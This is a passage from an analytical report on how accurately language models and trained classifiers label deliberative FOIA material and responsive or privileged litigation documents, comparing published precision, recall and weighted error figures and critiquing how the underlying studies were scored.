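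| Prompt | Precision (lenient) | Recall (lenient) | F1 (lenient) | F1 (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.474 | 0.352 | 0.404 | 0.038 |
| With explanation | 0.498 | 0.441 | 0.468 | 0.265 |
| With explanation and case law | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.030 |
| With explanation and header | 0.541 | 0.605 | 0.571 | 0.279 |
| With explanation, case law and header | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.584 | 0.015 |
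| Everything marked exempt | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.620 |

The longest prompt scored best under lenient scoring and worst under strict scoring of the same answers. Asking for case law made ChatGPT hedge about twice as often. It gave a "possibly" answer for 74% of paragraphs with the longest prompt, compared with 37% when the prompt included the header but did not ask for case law. Anyone who lets a model answer in prose has to decide how to count "likely", and the error rate depends heavily on that decision.

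Adding the header helped most. When the prompt asked only for an explanation, the header raised recall from 44% to 61% and precision from 50% to 54%. When the prompt also asked for case law, recall rose from 48% to 65% and precision fell by less than one percentage point. A header often shows whether a message stayed inside the government, while a single paragraph may not show this. The agency already has the header, so supplying it takes little effort.

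Even counting the "unsure" answers as "not exempt" raised the best F1 only to 0.610, just short of the 0.620 for marking everything exempt.

The researchers compared ChatGPT with a trained classifier that had scored an F1 of 0.704. The classifier was tested only on Kagan's files, where 38% of the non-trivial paragraphs were exempt, so marking everything exempt scored 0.548. The classifier beat that baseline by 0.156, while ChatGPT scored 0.036 below the equivalent baseline for its own test. But the classifier had learned from other paragraphs in the same files. Training on Rice's files instead gave a best F1 of 0.525, slightly below the baseline. An agency with a new custodian's files and no labels for them would have gained little from either method.

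Some of ChatGPT's errors were errors of law. One paragraph described an option for a bill on Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, under which the administration would state its principles and let agencies help congressional staff with their own bills. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph was not exempt from disclosure because it "discusses potential strategy options", but the privilege covers such discussions. It also called one plan for compensating uranium miners a final decision and an alternative plan protected advice, although both came from the same memo asking for a decision.

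ChatGPT's answers could also change between runs, even though the researchers had set it to vary its output as little as possible. When they repeated one prompt word for word, it added a mistaken paragraph about an exemption for law enforcement records. An agency that may have to defend a label therefore needs to keep the original answer, because running the prompt again may not reproduce it.

Baron and colleagues concluded that the model's accuracy, around 60%, was too low for an agency to rely on it. They suggested having the model answer the legal questions in order and showing it examples of good and bad answers.

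### Eight prompts and two small models

Larooij and Graus tested both suggestions in 2026. They used 4,502 of the MITRE sentences, 1,291 of them labelled "always deliberative". One of their two models was Qwen3.5 9B, which anyone can download and which ran on a single graphics card. They included it because an agency may be unable, for legal or political reasons, to send unreleased records to an outside company. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that Google sells for cheap, high-volume work. Both models had to answer 1 or 0, so there were no hedged answers to interpret.

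| Prompt | Qwen precision | Qwen recall | Qwen F2 | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | Gemini F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.493 | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.740 |
| Five random examples | 0.580 | 0.603 | 0.599 | 0.581 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| Five past mistakes | 0.646 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.640 |
| Legal steps | 0.542 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.507 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
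| Legal steps and past mistakes | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.731 | 0.558 | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Majority vote | 0.769 | 0.400 | 0.442 | 0.564 | 0.787 | 0.729 |
| Legal steps with a critic | 0.539 | 0.477 | 0.488 | 0.540 | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| Legal steps, past mistakes and a critic | 0.561 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.553 | 0.734 | 0.689 |

Marking all 4,502 sentences deliberative would score 0.668 on F2:

F2 = 5 × 0.287 / (1 + 4 × 0.287) = 0.668

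Only two of the eight Qwen prompts beat that, compared with six of the eight Gemini prompts.

One prompt consisted only of the question "Would the following be considered deliberative under FOIA exemption 5?" It gave no legal definition, so the models had to rely on their training for one. With this prompt, Qwen found fewer than half of the deliberative sentences, while Gemini found 81%, so a prompt that works on one model should be tested again before anyone uses it on another.

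For the next prompt, the researchers added five sentences with their correct labels, chosen at random from batches other than the one being tested. Qwen's recall rose and its precision fell. Gemini's recall fell from 81% to 65%, with little gain in precision. A different random choice of examples might have given different scores.

They then drew the examples from sentences that the model had mislabelled when given the bare question. For Qwen, these gave better precision and recall than random examples. For Gemini, they raised precision to 65% but lowered recall to 64%. Part of the reason may be that Qwen's earlier mistakes were mostly missed deliberative sentences, while Gemini's were mostly false alarms. The published rates imply about 700 misses and 244 false alarms for Qwen, and 248 misses and about 840 false alarms for Gemini. Although only five examples go into the prompt, the technique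 needs a supply of labelled sentences in which to find the mistakes.

The legal steps described earlier raised Qwen's recall from 46% to 75% but lowered its precision from 71% to 54%. Qwen found about 370 more deliberative sentences and gave about 570 more false alarms. Gemini did worse on both measures with these steps than with the bare question.

Qwen reached its best recall, 80%, when the prompt combined the legal steps with past mistakes, and its precision fell no further. Its F2 score was within 0.01 of Gemini's when Gemini was given only the question. This is the study's most useful result for an agency that has to keep its records in-house, because Qwen ran locally and needed a longer prompt but no outside service.

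The last three prompts used more than one call to the model. In the majority vote, the second call included the first answer along with the sentence, and a third call, which also included the earlier answers, broke any tie. The votes were therefore not independent. Qwen's precision rose to 77%, the highest in the study, while its recall fell to 40%, the lowest. Gemini's results hardly changed.

In the critic version, the second call looked for flaws in the first call's reasoning, and a third acted as judge if the two disagreed. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 sentences on which the judge sided with the critic:

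| Change | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From deliberative to not deliberative | 611 | 476 | 1,087 |
| From not deliberative to deliberative | 129 | 322 | 451 |
| Total | 740 | 798 | 1,538 |

More than half of the critic's changes were wrong. This is consistent with Qwen's overall results, where adding the critic lowered recall from 75% to 48% and left precision at 54%. The agency would have paid for two or three model calls per sentence to get worse labels. A stronger model might make a better critic, but a team should count its correct and wrong changes before relying on it.

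### Comparison with the BERT classifier

Larooij and Graus also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table of correct and incorrect labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TN is the number of true negatives. Perfect labels have an MCC of 1, and labels unrelated to the right answers have an MCC of 0. Flagging every passage can still produce a positive F1 or F2 score, but it makes the MCC formula divide by zero, and researchers usually count the result as 0.

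| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT classifier | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.590 |
| Qwen, bare question | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.556 | 0.493 | 0.444 |
| Qwen, legal steps and past mistakes | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.646 | 0.731 | 0.484 |
| Gemini, bare question | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.740 | 0.502 |
| Everything marked deliberative | 0.287 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.668 | 0 |

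BERT leads on precision, F1 and MCC, and the language models lead on recall and F2. Switching from the bare question to the best prompt raised Qwen's F2 by almost half, but raised its MCC only from 0.444 to 0.484. Most of the F2 gain came from Qwen answering "deliberative" more readily, and less of it came from Qwen getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of sentence.

BERT's scores are probably too high. Larooij and Graus took them from the earlier MITRE study and did not run the classifier again. The MITRE researchers had pooled the sentences from all the batches, split them into ten parts, and tested a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Sentences from the same email could therefore appear in both the training and the test data, and both always included the same custodians. The classifier would not have that advantage on a new official's files.

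Batch K2 is a harder test, because the trained classifiers had their lowest recall on it. BERT found 57% of its deliberative sentences, and the best of the other trained classifiers found 60%. Given the legal steps and past mistakes, Qwen found 75% and Gemini 83%, and Larooij and Graus report that precision stayed roughly the same. This is the best evidence that a language model handles unfamiliar files better, but it is limited. Because 41% of the sentences in K2 are deliberative, marking every sentence deliberative scores 0.78 on F2. With a recall of 75%, Qwen would need a precision of about 90% to match that score.

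The ranking of Gemini's prompts was also reversed on K2. The bare question had the highest recall on the whole collection, but its recall on K2 was 80%, lower than the longer prompt's. The researchers chose the best of eight prompts using the same sentences on which they report its score, which tends to overstate its performance slightly. An agency should choose its prompt on one set of labelled sentences and measure the error rate on another.

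The comparison is also unfair to BERT because the published figures show its performance at only one threshold. The classifier gives each sentence a score, and the user decides how high that score must be for the software to flag the sentence. Lowering the threshold would raise BERT's recall but reduce its precision. The published figures don't show what its precision would be at 80% recall.

Prevalence affects the result too. The best Qwen prompt flagged about 27% of the ordinary sentences and BERT flagged about 11%. Suppose both kept the same recall and false alarm rate in a file where 8% of the sentences were deliberative, as in batch K5, which the study left out:

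| Per 1,000 sentences, 80 of them deliberative | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57 | 23 | 97 | 37% | 0.60 |
| Qwen, legal steps and past mistakes | 64 | 16 | 250 | 20% | 0.50 |

BERT would now lead on F2 as well, and four out of five of Qwen's flags would be wrong. Real error rates would change somewhat with the type of document. Still, a FOIA office should estimate how much of its material is deliberative before choosing a method based on scores from a collection where 29% of the material was deliberative.

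### British and Dutch work, and stronger models

British researchers started earlier, using trained classifiers and studying other exemptions. Their main collection has 3,801 government documents, of which 502, or 13%, contain sensitive material on international relations, personal information or both. *SARA* (2024) cites a series of studies on that collection, including one that used the countries named in a document to estimate its risk. The researchers cannot share the documents because they still contain sensitive material, so outsiders cannot test newer models on them. The labels apply to whole documents and do not cover Section 35 of the UK Freedom of Information Act, which protects the formulation of government policy and is closer to the deliberative process privilege than the exemptions they do cover.

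Article 5.2 of the Dutch Open Government Act (Woo) similarly protects civil servants' views on policy. Larooij and Graus work at the University of Amsterdam, but they used the American collection. A Dutch ministry therefore can't tell from their error rates how well the same prompts would work on Dutch records under Dutch law.

They wrote their study for the first workshop on AI and open government, held in Singapore in June 2026. Graus's *AIOG 2026 program online* announced 14 peer-reviewed papers for the day. Graus organised the workshop with Jason Baron and Graham McDonald, who led much of the British work. Baron is also Reviewer A, whose paragraph labels underlie the MITRE sentence labels. All the American results therefore depend to some extent on one lawyer's reading of the privilege, whichever model produced them.

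These results don't show the limit of what current language models can do. ChatGPT-3.5 is obsolete, Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a budget model. Larooij and Graus chose their models to represent what an agency could realistically afford and be allowed to run, and they warn that other models may give different results. They also gave the models one sentence at a time, although headers had helped ChatGPT considerably. An agency that can run a stronger model on whole documents should measure the error rate again, because these figures could be far too pessimistic.

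### How much more a missed passage should count

Larooij and Graus prioritize recall, and Baron and colleagues report that FOIA reviewers do too. The argument for prioritizing recall is strongest if a person checks every suggestion, because a false alarm then wastes only the time needed to reject it.

Requesters can answer that wrongly withholding a passage is a legal error too. FOIA presumes that records are open, and courts read the exemptions narrowly. If an agency blacks out a factual sentence because the software flagged it, when it could have separated that sentence from the exempt text, the agency has broken the law, even if it was being careful. False alarms also harm requesters more when busy staff accept the software's suggestions without much thought.

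The argument matters for the choice of method, because the ranking of methods changes with the weight given to missed sentences and false alarms. The table below gives approximate error counts for the 4,502 sentences, calculated from the published precision and recall. The last three columns give total errors, counting each missed sentence as one, four or ten false alarms.

| Method | Missed | False alarms | Equal weights | Four to one | Ten to one |
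|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 374 | 339 | 713 | 1,835 | 4,079 |
| Qwen, legal steps and past mistakes | 258 | 873 | 1,131 | 1,905 | 3,453 |
| Gemini, bare question | 248 | 840 | 1,088 | 1,832 | 3,320 |
| Everything marked deliberative | 0 | 3,211 | 3,211 | 3,211 | 3,211 |

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, BERT is clearly best. If a miss counts as four false alarms, BERT and Gemini are practically tied, and BERT is still ahead of Qwen. Qwen has a higher F2 than BERT, even though F2 uses the same four-to-one weighting, because F2 measures the weighted errors against the number of deliberative sentences found. A method can therefore make up for extra errors by finding more of these sentences. An agency that wants the lowest weighted error total should calculate that total directly. By that measure, Qwen's best prompt overtakes BERT only if a miss is at least 4.6 times as bad as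 a false alarm.

If a missed deliberative sentence counts ten times as much as a false flag, marking every sentence deliberative gives the lowest weighted error. Anyone who uses that weighting can't treat these labels as final decisions, because even the best prompts missed about one deliberative sentence in five. Reviewers who put recall first therefore also have reason to have people read the sentences that the model did not flag.

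Suppose instead that wrongly withholding a sentence is four times as bad as wrongly releasing one. Withholding a flagged sentence is then worthwhile only if the label is more than 80% likely to be right. No method in the study had a precision above 80%, so a requester with those priorities would prefer the agency to release everything rather than withhold every sentence the software flagged.

Baron and colleagues wanted software to find a substantial share of the exempt text without wrongly flagging much of the rest. They thought that only studies of reviewers at work could find the best balance. Without such studies, they used F1, which gives equal weight to missed exempt text and wrongly flagged text.

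*Shadows of Transparency* (2026) describes a program that measured how much of the text area Dutch ministries had blacked out in documents released between 2018 and 2023. The overall share was fairly stable, but it differed substantially between ministries, and the defence ministry's share changed sharply from year to year. Some ministries hold more sensitive records than others, so these differences do not prove that any ministry withheld too much. To find that out, someone has to read a sample of the redacted passages and decide which ones the ministry should have released.

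## Error rates in litigation document review

Litigation review has more published error rates than FOIA review, partly because the companies that sell review software want to show that it works. Most of these rates are for responsiveness. In three studies published between 2024 and 2026, language models found 84% to 96% of the responsive documents, but between 29% and 85% of their "responsive" labels were correct. Much of that second range comes from differences in how common responsive documents were in each collection and in how the researchers treated documents the model labeled borderline. The evidence on attorney-client privilege is much weaker.

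### The Redgrave study

Cormack and Grossman re-analysed opioid documents from *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a study that the law firm Redgrave LLP published in June 2026. Robert Keeling, the firm's co-managing partner, and colleagues ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from the public archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Reviewers had to exclude documents that merely discussed opioid sales.

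For one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity's aiR. For the other, 24 reviewers from the company Cimplifi used active learning, in which a classifier learns from the reviewers' decisions as they work. They did not know they were taking part in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). A subject-matter expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and labelled 73 of them responsive. Robert Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives these results:

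| | aiR | 24-person team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

These percentages mean that aiR found about 64 of the 73 responsive documents and the team found about 47. With so few responsive documents, neither recall figure is accurate to within a few points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 93% for aiR and from 53% to 74% for the team. The intervals do not overlap, so aiR very probably had higher recall.

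Eighteen hours is too short for anyone to have read the documents that aiR flagged. It flagged about 220 of the 1,000 documents in the sample, which would be roughly 9,900 in the whole collection, and about seven in ten of those labels were wrong. If lawyers read the flagged documents at 50 an hour before handing them over, they would need another 200 hours. That would still be 80% less than the team's total, but a party gets the 98% saving that Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises only if it produces the documents unread. Reading them can also lower recall, as it did in Cormack and Grossman's re-analysis.

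Keeling argues that retrieving more documents is worth the extra reading in a high-stakes case, and says the study is not a benchmark for every matter. In *Gen AI TAR*, the legal-technology analyst Neil Cameron accepts that aiR did well at a hard yes-or-no task. But he objects to the headline of the authors' Law.com article, "Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert", because they compared aiR with only one active-learning workflow. They also did not test summaries, chronologies or privilege logs, which lawyers can produce with the same software.

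### How the team's own check reported 100%

The review team also ran a standard quality check on its work, and the check estimated its recall at 100%. Cameron considers this the most important result.

Reviewers using active learning stop when the unread documents seem unlikely to be responsive, then usually sample them to estimate how many are. This check assumes that the reviewers correctly judged every document they had read.

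Suppose a collection has 1,000 responsive documents. The classifier sends all of them to the reviewers, who wrongly reject 360. The unread pile has no responsive documents, so the sample drawn from it contains none and the estimated recall is 100%. The other side receives 640 of the 1,000, so the true recall is 64%.

The mistakes also affect the ranking. As Cameron explains, the wrongly rejected documents go back to the classifier as training examples, so it learns that documents like them are not responsive. Some similar documents may then end up in the unread pile. A sample of that pile could catch them, but not if the person reading it misunderstands the responsiveness test in the same way the reviewers did.

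The expert's sample exposed the problem because it came from the whole collection, including documents the team had read and rejected. Cameron reports that the authors attribute the 64% to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general. Cimplifi describes the study as a baseline and says that in real engagements the company adds quality control and expert oversight, which might well raise recall. The check would still be weak, because teams with 95% and 64% recall could both score 100% on it.

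Keeling writes on Relativity's website that the team's recall was 64% and that aiR beat the team, but does not mention that the team's own validation check had wrongly given a reassuring result.

### Ten changed decisions

After finishing the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that aiR had labelled responsive and the expert had not, this time with access to aiR's reasons and the passages it cited. The expert changed ten of the labels to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to borderline. The expert left the other 135 unchanged.

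Keeling concludes that aiR helped the expert find responsive documents that a careful blind reading had missed. He points out that the expert usually stood by the original decision, and so was not simply deferring to the software.

Cameron replies that nobody knows whether the reasons were correct or merely convincing, because no second expert reviewed the changes. If the ten changes were right, the expert had originally found only 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, the same as aiR's recall. If they were wrong, the expert had abandoned correct decisions because of well-written reasons.

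The expert reconsidered only documents on which a change would favour aiR. The published recall of 88% uses the blind labels, so the changes did not inflate it. With the revised labels, aiR would have found 74 of 83 responsive documents, or 89%, and its precision would rise to about 34%. The team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten relabelled documents it had found.

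Nobody rechecked the roughly 770 documents in the sample that both aiR and the expert had labeled "not responsive." Rechecking them could have lowered aiR's measured recall. If just 1% were responsive, aiR would have missed eight more responsive documents, and its recall would be 81%.

Ahmadia and colleagues, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), recommend a fairer procedure in which reviewers label the sample blind, re-examine every conflict in either direction, and log the labels they change. Cameron would add an independent expert to judge whether each change was a correction. It would also help to have the expert re-read some documents without aiR's reasons, since people change their minds on a second reading anyway. Comparing the documents re-read with and without the reasons would show how many changes the reasons had caused.

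### A regulator's subpoena

Keeling also led a test of aiR on documents from a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, describes the test. The sample was 1,600 documents, mainly emails and attachments, that lawyers had labelled during the case. The team wrote aiR's prompt from the original reviewers' instructions and tested it on two batches of fifty documents. In both batches aiR wrongly treated certain industry terms as signs of responsiveness, so the team revised the prompt each time.

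Two lawyers who had led the original review then made the reference labels, splitting the 1,600 documents between them. The version in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy gives these counts:

| aiR's answer | Documents | Responsive according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

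If only the "responsive" answers count, recall is 469 of 559, or 83.9%, and precision is 469 of 554, or 84.7%. If the borderline documents count as responsive too, recall rises to 96.2% and precision falls to 58.4%.

A team can instead have people read only the borderline documents, which make up 23% of the sample. If they label those documents correctly, recall is still 96% and precision is 86%. They should also read the documents for which the tool returned an error, since more than half of those were responsive.

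An earlier draft gave recall of 89% and precision of 85%. The published article does not explain why recall fell to 84%. The authors may have changed the reference labels. The published results table still has a row for documents identified in "conflict review", marked as not applicable. Checking only the conflicts would have missed any responsive documents that both aiR and the original reviewers overlooked, which would have inflated recall. This would fit the drop, but it is a guess. The published figures are the ones to cite.

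The published reference labels are less independent than those in the Redgrave study. The two lawyers had instructions to label each document without deferring to aiR or to the original reviewers, which suggests that they could see both sets of labels. No document went to both lawyers, so the study could not measure how often they would have agreed. The authors conclude that aiR matched the original reviewers on recall and produced fewer false positives, but the results table gives scores only for aiR.

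aiR had more trouble when it had to assign documents to ten issues from the subpoena. It disagreed with the original reviewers about at least one issue on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The two senior lawyers sided entirely with aiR on 167 of these and entirely with the reviewers on 126. On the other 87, each side was partly right. The article gives error counts for three issues:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 3 | Issue 8 |
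|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 17 | 64 | 50 |
| False positives | 76 | 36 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Recall from these counts | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| Precision from these counts | 18% | 64% | 100% |

Some of the rates printed in the article do not match its counts. For Issue 3, it gives recall of 64% and precision of 88%, but appears to have swapped the two figures. The 75% recall it gives for Issue 8 also does not match the counts. The senior lawyers checked only conflicts for this part of the study, so the true recall may be lower than both the printed rates and those calculated from the counts.

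Issue 1 covered only 2023, but aiR did not have access to the documents' dates, so it flagged documents on the right subject from the wrong years. A date filter applied before the review would have removed most of these. Issue 5 mostly involved spreadsheets and charts, and aiR tagged only 13 of the 57 documents that the original reviewers had tagged.

The researchers also tried aiR on the company's workpapers, a type of document specific to its industry, but gave up after fifty. The tool read each file separately, so it did not have the cover page that explained what the file was. It could not follow links to supporting documents or detect whether a box was ticked, and it had trouble telling a template's standard text from what someone had filled in. A better prompt would not supply the missing information. Before running a tool like this, a team should check which categories depend on dates,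 attachments or layout, and either add that information to the text or have people review those documents.

### The 2024 prototype

In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues from Relativity and elsewhere tested a prototype based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, during a live lawsuit. They built its prompt from the instructions that the human reviewers had received at the start of the case. The prototype had a recall of 96% and a precision of 60%, compared with 55% and 91% for the first-level human reviewers.

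The researchers counted GPT-4's borderline answers as responsive. When borderline answers were counted the same way in the later subpoena study, the results were almost identical, with 96% recall and 58% precision. The prototype's higher headline recall therefore does not show that the older tool was better at recognising responsive documents.

The sample counts imply that about 45% of the documents in the prototype's collection were responsive and that GPT-4 flagged 72% of the collection, including about half of the documents that were not responsive. It found nearly all the responsive documents partly because it flagged so much of the collection.

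Senior lawyers on the case made the reference labels for 547 documents, and they could see the first-level reviewers' labels and GPT-4's output, including its reasons. They read 90 of the documents that the reviewers had rejected and GPT-4 had flagged, and judged 38 responsive. Because each sampled document represents many others, those 38 decisions account for more than 40% of all the responsive documents in the estimate, and nearly all of GPT-4's lead over the reviewers depends on them. If GPT-4's reasons wrongly persuaded the lawyers even some of the time, the estimated lead is too large.

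Omrani and colleagues caution that first-level review does not always have low recall, and that the lawyers in this case did further quality control before producing documents. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The study is mainly useful for showing how early the pattern of high recall and many false alarms appeared.

### Attorney-client privilege

None of these three studies measured how well a model identifies privileged documents. Omrani and colleagues removed the instructions on privilege from their prompt because they expected irrelevant material to make the responsiveness labels worse. Keeling and others wrote about machine learning for privilege review in 2019, and *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* tested a neural network in 2021. Those methods learn from documents that lawyers have already labelled, so their error rates do not apply to a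 language model working from a description.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes the firm's own use of a language model for privilege review of roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. The tool was aiR for Privilege, another Relativity product. A lawyer first had to decide, for each law firm, lawyer and third party named in the documents, whether their presence on a message would create privilege, break it or make no difference. This took almost two weeks.

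This preparation gives the model some of the facts that it cannot get from a single document, but it also creates a new source of error. If the lawyer marks an opposing party's law firm as friendly, the tool may label every message to that firm as privileged, so a single mistake in this list can affect thousands of documents.

The tool then sorted the documents into those likely to be privileged, those not likely to be, and three categories in between: messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer, and documents whose status was unclear. The author found the categories useful for deciding what people should read next, but made little use of the tool's written reasons. The tool flagged documents broadly, so people still had to do a lot of checking.

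The author estimates that the review cost 75% less than having contract lawyers read every document, but reports no recall, precision or reference labels. Reviewers sampled documents from both the privileged and the non-privileged groups, using signs of privilege to choose where to look. This is a sensible way to find mistakes quickly, but the sample is not representative, so it cannot show how common mistakes are.

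Recall that is good for responsiveness review can be unacceptable for privilege review. Keeling and colleagues cite 70% to 75% as widely accepted for responsiveness. Suppose a party is about to produce 100,000 documents, 5,000 of which are privileged. If a tool finds 84% of the privileged ones, as aiR did with responsive documents in the subpoena case, and nobody checks the documents it doesn't flag, the opponent will receive 800 privileged documents, or 200 if recall is 96%.

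A recall that high is also hard to confirm. A random sample of 1,000 documents from this set would contain about 50 privileged ones. If the tool found 48 of them, its measured recall would be 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 99%. In the whole set, it could have missed anywhere from about 50 to almost 700 privileged documents. A firm that wants to rely on the labels needs a larger sample, labelled by a lawyer who knows the client's legal team and cannot see the tool's answers.

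### How to read a vendor's figure

Everlaw, which sells review software, tested its tool on four datasets that people had already reviewed. Pasternak reports in *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* that the tool was generally about as accurate as human reviewers. In the one case that allowed a direct comparison, the tool's recall was 36% higher than the first-level reviewers'.

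Software cannot score higher than human reviewers when the reviewers' own labels are the reference, because it is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. A direct comparison needs labels from someone else, preferably a more senior lawyer who has seen neither set of answers. The "36%" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the human reviewers had a recall of 55%, the first would bring it to 75% and the second to 91%.

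Prevalence explains much of the difference in precision between studies. The last column of this table shows what each precision would be if 7.3% of the documents were responsive, as in the opioid sample, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged.

| Method and collection | Prevalence | Recall | Reported precision | Precision at 7.3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prototype, 2024 lawsuit | 45% | 96% | 60% | 13% |
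| First-level reviewers, 2024 lawsuit | 45% | 55% | 91% | 48% |
| aiR, subpoena case, borderline left out | 35% | 84% | 85% | 45% |
| aiR, subpoena case, borderline included | 35% | 96% | 58% | 17% |
| aiR, opioid archive | 7.3% | 88% | 29% | 29% |
| 24-person team, opioid archive | 7.3% | 64% | 39% | 39% |

The gap between aiR's precision in the subpoena case (85%) and in the opioid archive (29%) shrinks from 56 points to 16. The harder responsiveness test may account for some of the remaining gap. A buyer whose collection has few responsive documents should expect precision closer to the figures in the last column than to the advertised figure.

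The margin of error for recall depends on how many responsive documents the test included, which may be much smaller than the total. The Redgrave sample had 73, so its recall figure for aiR could easily be off by eight points. The subpoena sample had 559, which reduces the margin to about three. HaystackID (2025), an e-discovery company, tested its methods on about 30,000 documents, which makes chance errors very small. But its team had previously reviewed those documents by conventional methods, and if a score relies on those earlier labels, a larger sample does not correct the reviewers' mistakes.

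HaystackID also reused the dataset from its previous experiments, which makes it easier to compare set-ups. But if the vendor picks the best prompt on those documents and then advertises its score on them, the score tends to overstate the prompt's recall. For example, if ten prompts each had a true recall of 80% and made unrelated mistakes, the highest score among them on a test with 50 responsive documents would be expected to be about 88%. Prompts for the same task tend to share mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller.

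Vendors may also leave out files that their software cannot read. In the subpoena case, such files made up about 6% of the documents. If they were as likely to be responsive as the others and nobody reviewed them separately, aiR's recall for the whole collection would be 79% instead of 84%.

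## Testing whether the labels follow the legal concept or the wording

A model can label most passages correctly without applying the legal test, because privileged passages tend to use similar language. Officials who recommend something write "should" and "propose", and emails asking for legal advice usually have a lawyer's name at the top. Such words, formats and markings are surface cues, which often accompany a legal category but don't determine whether it applies. A model that relies on them does well when the wording matches the legal category. It mislabels a recommendation written without words like "should", or a statistic introduced with "I think", and an overall score can hide both errors.

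### What a verb-spotter can score

Suppose a file contains 1,000 passages, 300 of them privileged, and a program labels a passage privileged whenever it finds an opinion verb such as "think", "recommend" or "suggest".

| | With an opinion verb | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Not privileged | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The program labels 830 passages correctly (270 + 560), so its accuracy is 83%. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 66%. But it is wrong on all 170 passages where the wording and the legal concept imply different labels. These passages, called conflict cases, are the 30 privileged passages without an opinion verb and the 140 unprivileged passages with one.

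Compare the program with a lawyer who applies the legal test but slips on 17% of passages of every kind.

| Passages | Number | Program correct | Lawyer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, with a verb | 270 | 270 | 224 |
| Privileged, without | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Not privileged, with a verb | 140 | 0 | 116 |
| Not privileged, without | 560 | 560 | 465 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 830 |

The lawyer and the program both have an accuracy of 83%. The program has the higher F2 (0.84 against 0.79), so a team that prioritises recall would choose it. But on the 170 conflict cases, the lawyer gets 141 right and the program gets none right.

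The program's score also depends on the file. If a file has many letters from campaigners, half of its unprivileged passages might contain an opinion verb. The lawyer's accuracy would still be 83%, but the program's accuracy would fall to 62% and its precision to 44%.

### The wording of deliberative sentences

Larooij and Graus looked for cues of this kind in the Clinton White House sentences. They counted six kinds of marker: stative verbs such as "want", reporting verbs such as "suggest", modal verbs such as "could", cognitive verbs such as "believe", first-person words, and words about the future such as "soon". They compared 268 deliberative sentences with 1,750 others, using only sentences that all eight of their prompting methods had labelled correctly.

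| Share of sentences with | Deliberative | Not deliberative |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more kinds of marker | 92.2% | 29.7% |
| No marker | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| A first-person word | 84.7% | 35.2% |
| A modal verb | 75.0% | 16.9% |
| A cognitive verb | 32.1% | 6.1% |
| A word about the future | 3.4% | 1.7% |

These figures are equally consistent with two explanations. The model may be detecting deliberation, which officials happen to express with phrases like "I think we should", or it may be responding only to the phrases. Such wording is also partly inherent in the legal concept. A recommendation is an opinion about what someone should do, so a lawyer would also treat "we should" as evidence, and a model that ignored it would miss relevant evidence.

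The choice of sentences makes it even harder to separate the two accounts. The analysis covers only 21% of the deliberative sentences and 55% of the others. It leaves out the mistakes that would reveal a reliance on wording, such as missing a recommendation because the sentence lacked the usual verbs, or flagging a fact because the sentence began with "I believe".

Every method correctly labelled the roughly 520 non-deliberative sentences that had two or more kinds of marker, which rules out the simplest version of the wording account, that the methods only detect markers. One printed example, with four kinds of marker, is an invitation to "think about how good people could have done things" that were wrong. A model could still be using a more specific cue, such as an opinion verb together with "I" or "we". The reverse case could barely be tested, because only one of the 268 deliberative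 sentences (0.4%) had no marker. The printed example begins "Give all primary civil authority to HCFA", the agency that then ran Medicare.

The counts are also rough. In the printed examples, they include "state" and "agreement" as markers, although both are nouns there, not verbs. A better analysis would use all 4,502 sentences, including those the models got wrong, and report error rates for deliberative sentences with few markers and factual sentences with many. Another team could do this because the sentences, prompts and code are public.

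### Markings that give the answer away

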